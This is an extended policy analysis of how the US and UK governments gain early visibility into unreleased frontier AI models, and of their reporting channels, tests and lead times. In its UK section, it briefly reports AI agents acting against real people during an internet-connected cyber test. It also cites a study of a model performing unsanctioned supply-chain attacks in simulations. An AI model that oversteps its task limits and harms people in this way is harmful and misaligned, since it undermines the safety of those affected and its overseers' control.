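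Overestimating or underestimating China's AI progress would be dangerous. If China bought chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistook the purchase for a superintelligence project, the United States might attack a harmless programme. If Washington overlooked a new Chinese algorithm, it might not act until China had won. The article cites DeepSeek's R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, as evidence that such surprises happen.

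Visibility into American companies would help with only part of this. Officials who knew which inputs had produced the latest American advances could better choose what to watch in China. They would also know whether an American project was advanced enough to frighten Beijing. But if no American company were close to superintelligence, Beijing would have little reason to believe Washington when it said so. The argument also concerns a technology that does not yet exist, so it is a weaker reason for notice today than the need for time to patch software.

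### Is public information enough?

A critic can point out that none of the published gap estimates above required a new reporting law. Analysts can download Chinese models, count chips, track where researchers move and read technical papers. R1 surprised Washington even though DeepSeek's progress was public, and knowing about unreleased American models would not have prevented the surprise.

The formula partly supports the critic. If the hidden leads in the two countries are about equal, the public gap is close to the true gap. The leads would have to differ by several months to change most of the conclusions in the table. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for only 42 days before the company announced it, which suggests that hidden American leads can be short. But Anthropic did not put the model on sale when it announced it, and companies may hold back future models for longer, especially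 if those models speed up their own research. The public gap is therefore a reasonable first estimate, but it could become misleading without anyone outside the companies noticing.

Bad information about the domestic frontier could also be worse than none. Suppose the hidden American lead is one month but a company tells officials it is six. With the other figures unchanged, they would think they had ten months when they had five, and might postpone urgent work. Officials would need test results to guard against this. The missile gap showed the harm of the opposite error, overestimating a rival.

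Even an accurate report of a large lead could encourage haste if leaders decided to make the lead permanent. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how dangerous that would be. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that greater speed will make accidents, misuse and conflict more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks that the greater danger is a long period in which neither country knows what the other has, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Her argument favours openness between rivals more than confidential notices, because a report that only Washington reads would leave Beijing as uncertain as before. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that a government may attack because of what it believes about a rival's AI, even if the belief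 is wrong.

For some defences, the gap between foreign and domestic models hardly matters. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank preparing for the next such attack needs to know what freely available models can do to its network, and its staff can download and test them.

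## What does the US government now get to see?

No federal law requires an American company to tell the government about a model that exists only inside the company. Federal officials can't download such a model and test it themselves, as a bank can with a downloadable Chinese model, so they depend on voluntary agreements and on requests that companies find hard to refuse. The only binding reporting requirements are in state laws, and the reports go to state officials.

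### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

AI developers had to report to the federal government for less than 15 months. Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. The order's reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

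A company could work out in advance whether a planned model would pass that threshold, and it had to report its plans before training began. No later federal arrangement has applied so early in a model's development. However, the amount of computing used to train a model only roughly indicates what it can do. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but Trump repealed the order before the department finished the rule.

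The testing agreements continued after the change of president. Under the 2024 versions, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the body now called CAISI access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI filled part of the first gap in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing before and after release, as well as related research. Meta was not among the five companies. CAISI was unsettled at the time, since its previous director, who had worked at Anthropic,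 had reportedly lost the job after four days.

These agreements are the broadest federal channel now in use, because CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. But they are memorandums of understanding, which a company can normally leave. They also appear to cover only models that a company plans to release, as Rosen and Covino noted.

Just before the May announcement, newspapers reported that the White House was considering a much larger role. Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was by then about as capable. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes the options, which included a formal government review of all new models. Some officials preferred to let the government see each model before its release but not block it. The order Trump signed a month later was close to this second option, but participation was voluntary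 for companies.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The rules on frontier models are in section 3 of the order, signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to put them into practice.

Section 3(a) directs the agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes each decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Under the text published in the Federal Register, the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its model's results.

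Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that this part of the system is not voluntary. He wrote that the NSA decides using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", and that a company can refuse only the next step, handing over access. Breaking Defense (2026) made the same point. They are right about models on sale, which the NSA can test as any customer could. But the agency can't test an unreleased model until the developer provides it, so the part of the order that companies can't refuse gives the government no lead time.

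The secrecy of the test makes things harder for companies that want to cooperate. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will meet the threshold. Under the 2023 order, they could find out with a calculation.

Section 3(b)(i) partly makes up for this by letting developers ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies. It is the most promising clause for early warning, since a developer could ask months before release and before its own staff start using the model. But the government has to wait for the developer to ask, and the order sets no deadline for doing so.

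Under Section 3(b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, often describe this as 30 days before public release. But Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the general public, so a window counted back from public release would never have opened. If the 30 days were counted back from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the window would have opened on 8 March, 12 days after the company's staff began using the model. Some customers were trying the model by 26 March. If they counted as trusted partners, the window would have opened no later than 24 February, the first day of internal use.

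However, 30 days is the maximum, so a company that gave the government its model the day before its partners received it would still comply with the wording of the order.

The same clause makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure. These rules protect both the company and the public, because a government that collects details of the best unreleased models becomes a target for spies, a risk the Congressional Research Service raises. Under the lead-time test, a theft from a government computer would bring forward $t_H$, the date when hostile actors get the capability, and could take away more time than the notice had given defenders.

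Under section 3(b)(iii) of the order, developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. Officials had no recognised part in that choice when they opposed wider access to Mythos Preview. The order gives them one, provided the developer agrees. Ropes & Gray points out that the choice could also distort competition, since some companies would get the best models before others.

Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models, but the government kept whatever powers it had under other laws.

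The rest of the order is mostly about using what officials learn. Section 2 directs CISA to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm findings and distribute patches. These are sensible responses to the slow repairs that followed Mythos Preview, but the order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

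### Buying models for the armed forces and spies

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which concerns the government's own use of AI. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists its other aims, including buying from several vendors, building high-security computing centres and setting up a reserve of outside experts.

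A presidential memorandum binds agencies but cannot by itself oblige a company to report anything. It could still produce information, because staff who use a model every day learn what it can do. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the memorandum as an admission that secrecy rules and slow procurement had left the armed forces behind the commercial market. The memorandum tells agencies to close the gap between publicly available models and those that national security staff can use. An agency that closed this gap completely would get each new model on the same day as the public, which would be a great improvement but would give it no lead time.

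The memorandum may be more relevant to the premise about hostile access. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centres and models, which could include joint testing and sharing intelligence about threats. Better security delays theft, which extends any lead time a government has.

### What happened in June

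The limits of this voluntary arrangement became clear within two weeks. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. A Trump administration directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, and the Commerce Department enforced it through export controls. Anthropic then took both models offline for everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline. The same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become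 "the long-term default". It released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July.

Critics attacked both the evidence and the procedure. Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the action had a factual basis. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, without any law or oversight. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) later reported that the restrictions had also temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5.

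The order of events suggests that officials were at least getting involved earlier. They stopped Anthropic's models days after launch but reached OpenAI before the general release of GPT-5.6. Forlini reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July.

It is harder to say how the events in June affected companies' willingness to share information. A developer that has seen a competitor's product taken off the market has good reason to consult officials before a release, but also to describe its model as modestly as it can and to prefer oral briefings to detailed test results. OpenAI stressed that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, which may well be true but was also in its interest to say. Government access to information about models is separate in principle from government control over them, but companies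 will find it hard to treat the two separately if the officials who receive the information can use it against them.

### The August framework

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but it has not published the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that officials went through the framework on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

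One of its terms did become public. The White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference he wanted American open models to become the world's preferred choice.

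Excluding open-weight models is odd if the purpose is to give defenders time. Anthropic withdrew its hosted models in June, but nobody can recall published weights, so early notice is worth more for an open-weight model than for an equally capable hosted one. The administration could reply that open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so officials will usually have tested something stronger already. That is true only while the gap lasts, and only if the closed models' developers took part.

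Cairncross defended the voluntary approach by saying that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished, and that the government needed a flexible way to exchange information with companies. His argument is strong against writing technical thresholds into law but much weaker against a simple duty to notify, which would not need to change as models improved.

At the end of August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a public event, "We want access to all the models." Presumably the agency did not yet have access to all of them. He did not name any company or say whether one had shared an unreleased model. Defense One cautions that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or using one to test the security of classified networks. It also notes that his remarks did not show that the pre-release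 programme was fully working.

### Progress towards breaking encryption

Companies have also given the government early notice outside the 30-day window. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks had begun in the summer. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and the NSA brought forward a public warning to adopt newer encryption.

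VandeHei names no sources, and the NSA has disputed part of the story. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports the agency's denial, while *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. There is better evidence for the discoveries themselves, which OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December. The companies said that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

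If VandeHei's account is right, this is a better case for early notice than Mythos Preview. Replacing encryption across banks, governments and phone networks takes years, so a few months matter. The NSA knows more about encryption than almost anyone, and it could confirm that replacement encryption already existed. The banks and software companies that have to install it heard the warning only in December, months after the NSA did. Some of that time probably went into checking the mathematics and writing guidance, and an earlier warning might have told attackers where to look, but defenders outside the government could not use those months to prepare.

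VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. The public record confirms only the interventions in June. If there have been others, section 3(c) describes how the system works in law better than how it works in practice, and the government sees considerably more than it admits.

### The White House accord

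On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026) sets out the accord's four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works. All of them report to an independent board committee, which makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

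The government is not part of that chain. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord's terms similarly.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

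The accord gives the government almost no information about any model. Officials, like anyone else, will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor and published a plan, but they will not learn what the auditor found unless the company tells them. The accord could still help indirectly, because it commits companies to watching for dangerous capabilities during training, a period when no federal arrangement requires them to report. A company that keeps this promise will have results to share if CAISI or the NSA asks.

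The administration's AI task force, which negotiated the dates, may ask for more. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work, which would end in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers that covers biosecurity and the control of models as well as cybersecurity, so it could lead to a wider scheme than the June order's cyber threshold.

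### What companies must tell the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the only US law in effect that makes companies report on internal use of their models. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over $10^{26}$ operations. They must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company proposes in writing. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It includes the risk of a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

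Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a company discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, it would not have to report the theft on that ground alone, even though the theft would have ended the government's lead time.

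New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar duty for internal use and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits are the best available answer to Charnock and colleagues' worry that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check.

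These laws bind companies in a way no federal measure now does, but the officials who receive the reports can do little with them. An emergency services office plans for earthquakes and wildfires, has no classified intelligence about foreign hackers, and cannot order a federal agency to patch its computers. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government but has no equivalent provision for the summaries of internal use. Only staff with a specific need to know may read those summaries.

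Mythos Preview shows how little such a summary may achieve. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic's staff began using the model, yet the office that receives the summaries relied on a security company's account for its April bulletin. Perhaps Anthropic's summary did not cover the model in any detail, or the staff who wrote the bulletin were not allowed to see the summary.

The state reporting requirements may not last, either. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. If Congress replaced the state laws without keeping their rules on internal use, the only mandatory reports on internal use would end.

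### The time before the clock starts

The table compares all these channels.

| Channel | Risks it covers | Stage | Binding on companies? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order (repealed) | Broad, including cyber and biological | From plans to train | Yes | Commerce Department |
| CAISI agreements | Cyber, biological and chemical, among others | Before and after public release | No | CAISI |
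| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber | During development if the developer asks; up to 30 days before partners get the model | No | NSA and other federal agencies |
| NSPM-11 | Depends on what agencies buy the model for | Mostly once a model is on the market | No | Defence and intelligence agencies |
| White House accord | Cyber, biological, chemical and loss of control | Training and deployment | No | The company's own board |
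| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | About every three months during internal use; within 15 days of an incident | Yes | State emergency services office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar, but within 72 hours of an incident | Yes, from January 2027 | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Annual audits from 2028, as well as incident reports | Yes, from January 2027 | State officials |

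The argument for visibility assumes that decisive capabilities may appear first within companies, but the only binding channels that reach inside companies are at the state level. It also assumes that governments hold defences companies lack. In the US, that means the NSA, CISA and the health agencies, but none of them has a right to the state reports. Biological defence needs the most time, and for that the federal government has to rely on CAISI's agreements, which describe access in relation to a release.

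A clock that runs back from release leaves a blind period. Let $t_I$ be the first day of internal use, $t_P$ the day on which trusted partners get the model, and $W$ the length of the government's preview. Officials then know nothing for

$$\max(0,\ t_P-t_I-W).$$

With a full 30-day preview, the blind period is 12 days for a model like Mythos Preview, which spent 42 days inside the company. For a model used internally for six months, it would be about 153 days. At the rate Commey assumed for theft and independent replication, a sophisticated adversary would have a 3 percent chance of getting the capability during the shorter blind period and 33 percent during the longer one. The 30-day preview therefore works tolerably well as long as companies release their models quickly.

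The 30-day clock does not help with a model that a company never releases, because $t_P$ never arrives and the clock never starts. Half of the researchers who gave a clear view in the interviews on automated AI research expected companies to keep such models to themselves. A company could use one to build its next several products, and thieves could steal it at any time.

Congress has considered making tests compulsory, but its proposals also mostly tie them to release. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a 2025 House bill, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A July 2026 bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) has a section on enabling tests of frontier models "prior to public release".

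Starting the clock on the first day of internal use would be better but not enough, because the February version of Mythos Preview was much weaker than the one partners received in April. Developers would need to notify officials again when a model improved sharply. Section 3(b)(i) offers a way to do this because it already covers models under development. The agencies could ask each developer to contact them whenever an internal model first beats the developer's best public model by an agreed margin on a standard hacking or biology test. Companies already run such tests, and they would not need to know the classified threshold to tell when a model had passed the agreed margin. The agencies could add this request to the framework without a new law, although a company could still ignore it.

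## What does the UK government get to see, and on whose terms?

British officials also rely on companies to volunteer information about unreleased models. Most of those companies are American, so the US government can stop them from sharing information, as it did for a few weeks in September and October 2026. Most countries have few or no frontier developers, so Britain's experience shows how useful early notice might be to them.

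### The AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It grew out of a £100 million taskforce that ministers had launched earlier that year. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers hoped its tests would give early warning. They argued that outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models, and that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

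Ministers did not give the institute any power to demand a model, and it still has none. It is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe and has no say over their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on companies' goodwill and that giving it legal powers would take new legislation. It works through agreements instead, such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company.

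Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. Bloomberg has described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. It pays less than the private sector but has attracted leading researchers.

On 14 February 2025, the UK government (2025) changed the "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do, which was to study serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. He said its scientists were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". A written statement to the UK Parliament added that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. That is not quite right,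 because the 2023 paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of the institute's first tests. The change therefore narrowed the official remit but kept the cyber and biological work that matters most for early warning.

### How British security policy treats AI

The main security documents of 2025 are mostly about using AI and coping with its misuse. The Strategic Defence Review urged the armed forces to adopt AI and autonomous systems faster. The National Security Strategy included AI among the technologies in which Britain should build its own strength. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their networks, judged that keeping pace with frontier AI would be critical to the country's cyber resilience. That judgement gives the government a reason to follow frontier AI closely, but it does not entitle the government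 to see companies' unreleased models.

By 2026 ministers were talking more about control. Three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Kendall (2026), then technology secretary, gave the speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. According to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, she warned that countries that fail to master the defining technology of their age risk losing control over their own security. She promised a plan for AI hardware and more support for British technology companies.

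The AI Security Institute has come closest to saying that governments need to look inside companies. On 12 October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". If so, a test shortly before release comes too late to catch some of them. But the institute added that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

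### What early access produced

Anthropic gave the institute early access to Mythos Preview, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare the model fairly with older ones.

Some of these tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a program to find a hidden piece of data. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, and that no model could solve any of them before April 2025. A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while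 Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The trend may be more useful to a government than any single score. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than even the faster trend predicted,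 though the institute could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

The government's response took longer than the tests. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that in October Narayan prepared to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. The government also planned to use frontier AI to defend its own departments and to give businesses more help from the NCSC. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that officials were planning new arrangements for responding to incidents.

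Those plans came 188 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the institute's findings were only one likely influence on them. The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. The earlier estimate was that organisations could patch severe flaws widely in 101 days. Britain had good information in the spring, so the delay is another example of the gap between warning and response.

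### The September request

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had released its latest model without sending it to the institute, the first time the company had done this. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad.

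Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported the likely reason on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. The US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

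If the policy existed in April, the US government did not apply it consistently. The institute was testing Mythos Preview by mid-May at the latest, but CISA did not get full access until June.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, though it declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI's position is less clear, and it declined to comment to Bloomberg. Four days after Politico's story, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described tests the institute had run before the model's release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. OpenAI may have shared the model before the White House made its request, or after US agencies had finished with it.

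Both companies had also launched models on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these too. The institute could at least try them as an ordinary customer, but customers only get access after release and with the safeguards on.

The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported the change. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers could again give the institute early access without clashing with the administration. Butcher credits private lobbying by Narayan with the reversal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between Politico's story and the restoration of access. But Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the institute went without the company's best model for at least 32 days.

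Butcher calls the original message an order, but most other reports call it a request. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, which had good reason to comply with a request after the June export controls on its models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that those controls covered even the company's own foreign employees.

In August, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber test with internet access. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most of its testing resumed only at the end of September, after it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. For most of September, the institute could not have run the paused tests on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had supplied the model.

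Testing has continued since the reversal. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers its hardest simulated network so far. The network had no deliberately planted weakness, and both models broke into it with their safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was still giving the institute more access than ordinary customers get. It is unclear whether the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November.

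### The cost of going second

The lead-time test can include an ally's review. Let $A$ be the number of days for which US agencies have a model and British ones do not. Britain's lead time is then

$$t_H - t_N - A,$$

where $t_N$ is the date on which the US government learned of the capability. Suppose American officials get a model on 1 March and hostile actors have an equivalent on 1 September, 184 days later. If Britain waits 32 days, it has 152 days left, which is enough for the 101-day patching campaign. If it waits 90 days, it has 94 and is a week short.

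Going second therefore matters little when the company keeps the model from the public for months, and matters most when release follows quickly. If US agencies used the full 30-day preview under Executive Order 14409 and the institute had to wait for them to finish, British testers would get the model on the same day as the company's trusted partners.

The US government has some good reasons to go first. British networks run much of the same software as American ones, so when the NSA finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it, Britain gets the fix too. Each additional government that holds a model also gives thieves another target. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian that the companies themselves could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. But these points justify careful handling more than a fixed order, because British and American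 agencies could run their tests at the same time.

Without early access, the institute could still test any open-weight model and any model on public sale. The greatest loss would be access to models like Mythos 5.1, which the developer offers only to selected organisations. Britain might not find out for itself what such a model could do until some company released an equivalent to the public, and by then hostile actors would have it too.

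### Ways to depend less on permission

A treaty with the United States could give British testers access to unreleased models on the same day as American testers, or after a fixed maximum delay. It would be harder to reverse than a private understanding between officials, and the two countries already exchange more sensitive material. Britain also has something to offer, since American testers use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. But companies share unreleased models with the US government voluntarily, so it cannot guarantee Britain access to them.

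A treaty could also take years. British scientists helped develop the atomic bomb during the Second World War, yet in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most American nuclear secrets. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

That history is an argument for building a British frontier model, or at least buying more influence over American ones. RUSI notes that a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British model. No foreign government could switch off such a model, and the engineers who built it would help officials judge claims from abroad. But it would be expensive, and if it were less capable than the leading companies' newest models, it would not show officials what those models could do.

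Buying early access to American models would be cheaper and faster, and the government's plan to protect its departments with frontier AI gives it contracts to bargain with. But a US export order overrides a promise to a British customer. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services. Britain could ask AI companies for a similar commitment, though a court case might easily outlast the lead time.

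Parliament could instead require any company that sells frontier models in Britain to notify the institute about them. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The European Union already has a similar law, the AI Act, which lets officials demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. A British law would bind companies that preferred to stay silent and could be particularly effective with Google DeepMind, which has many of its staff in London.

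However, a law based on sales would miss a model that a company kept for internal use or offered only to Americans. A company given contradictory orders by Britain and the US would probably obey the government that could do it more harm. RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The British institute has done well partly because it is not a regulator, and companies might become less candid if its requests carried penalties. A duty only to notify would carry less of this risk than a power to inspect. The planned amendments to the cyber bill would provide neither, since they concern breaches at infrastructure companies, which happen after attackers have the capability.

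Shared testing would be the easiest option to start. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, which completed its first joint guidance on testing in July. So far its members mainly exchange methods, but they could divide the testing between them, so that a company dealt with one team of testers instead of ten and each government received the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute is well placed to act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. However, a larger group would make leaks more likely, and the US government could still decide which models the others saw.

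Britain and the United States could begin with a smaller version, since their testing bodies have already assessed a Chinese model together. American officials could run British tests alongside their own on each new American model and send the British government the results the same day. The British institute would not need to hold the model, which would answer the US government's worry about sharing it. British officials could not try the model on their own networks, but they could start preparations that need only a warning, such as stronger login checks and safer network settings.

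## Can a government tell what an unreleased model can do?

Sharing test results helps Britain or anyone else only if the tests find the abilities that matter. Testers can show convincingly that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, and several groups reported in late 2026 that this was getting harder still.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers pick a particular harm and give the model tasks that require the skills needed to cause it. The tasks should be new, because a model may remember answers it saw in training. Anthropic used an unpublished problem from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, to test how well Mythos Preview could design genetic sequences. Governments are collecting private tasks too. CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with the company Scale on a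 test of chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a platform that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

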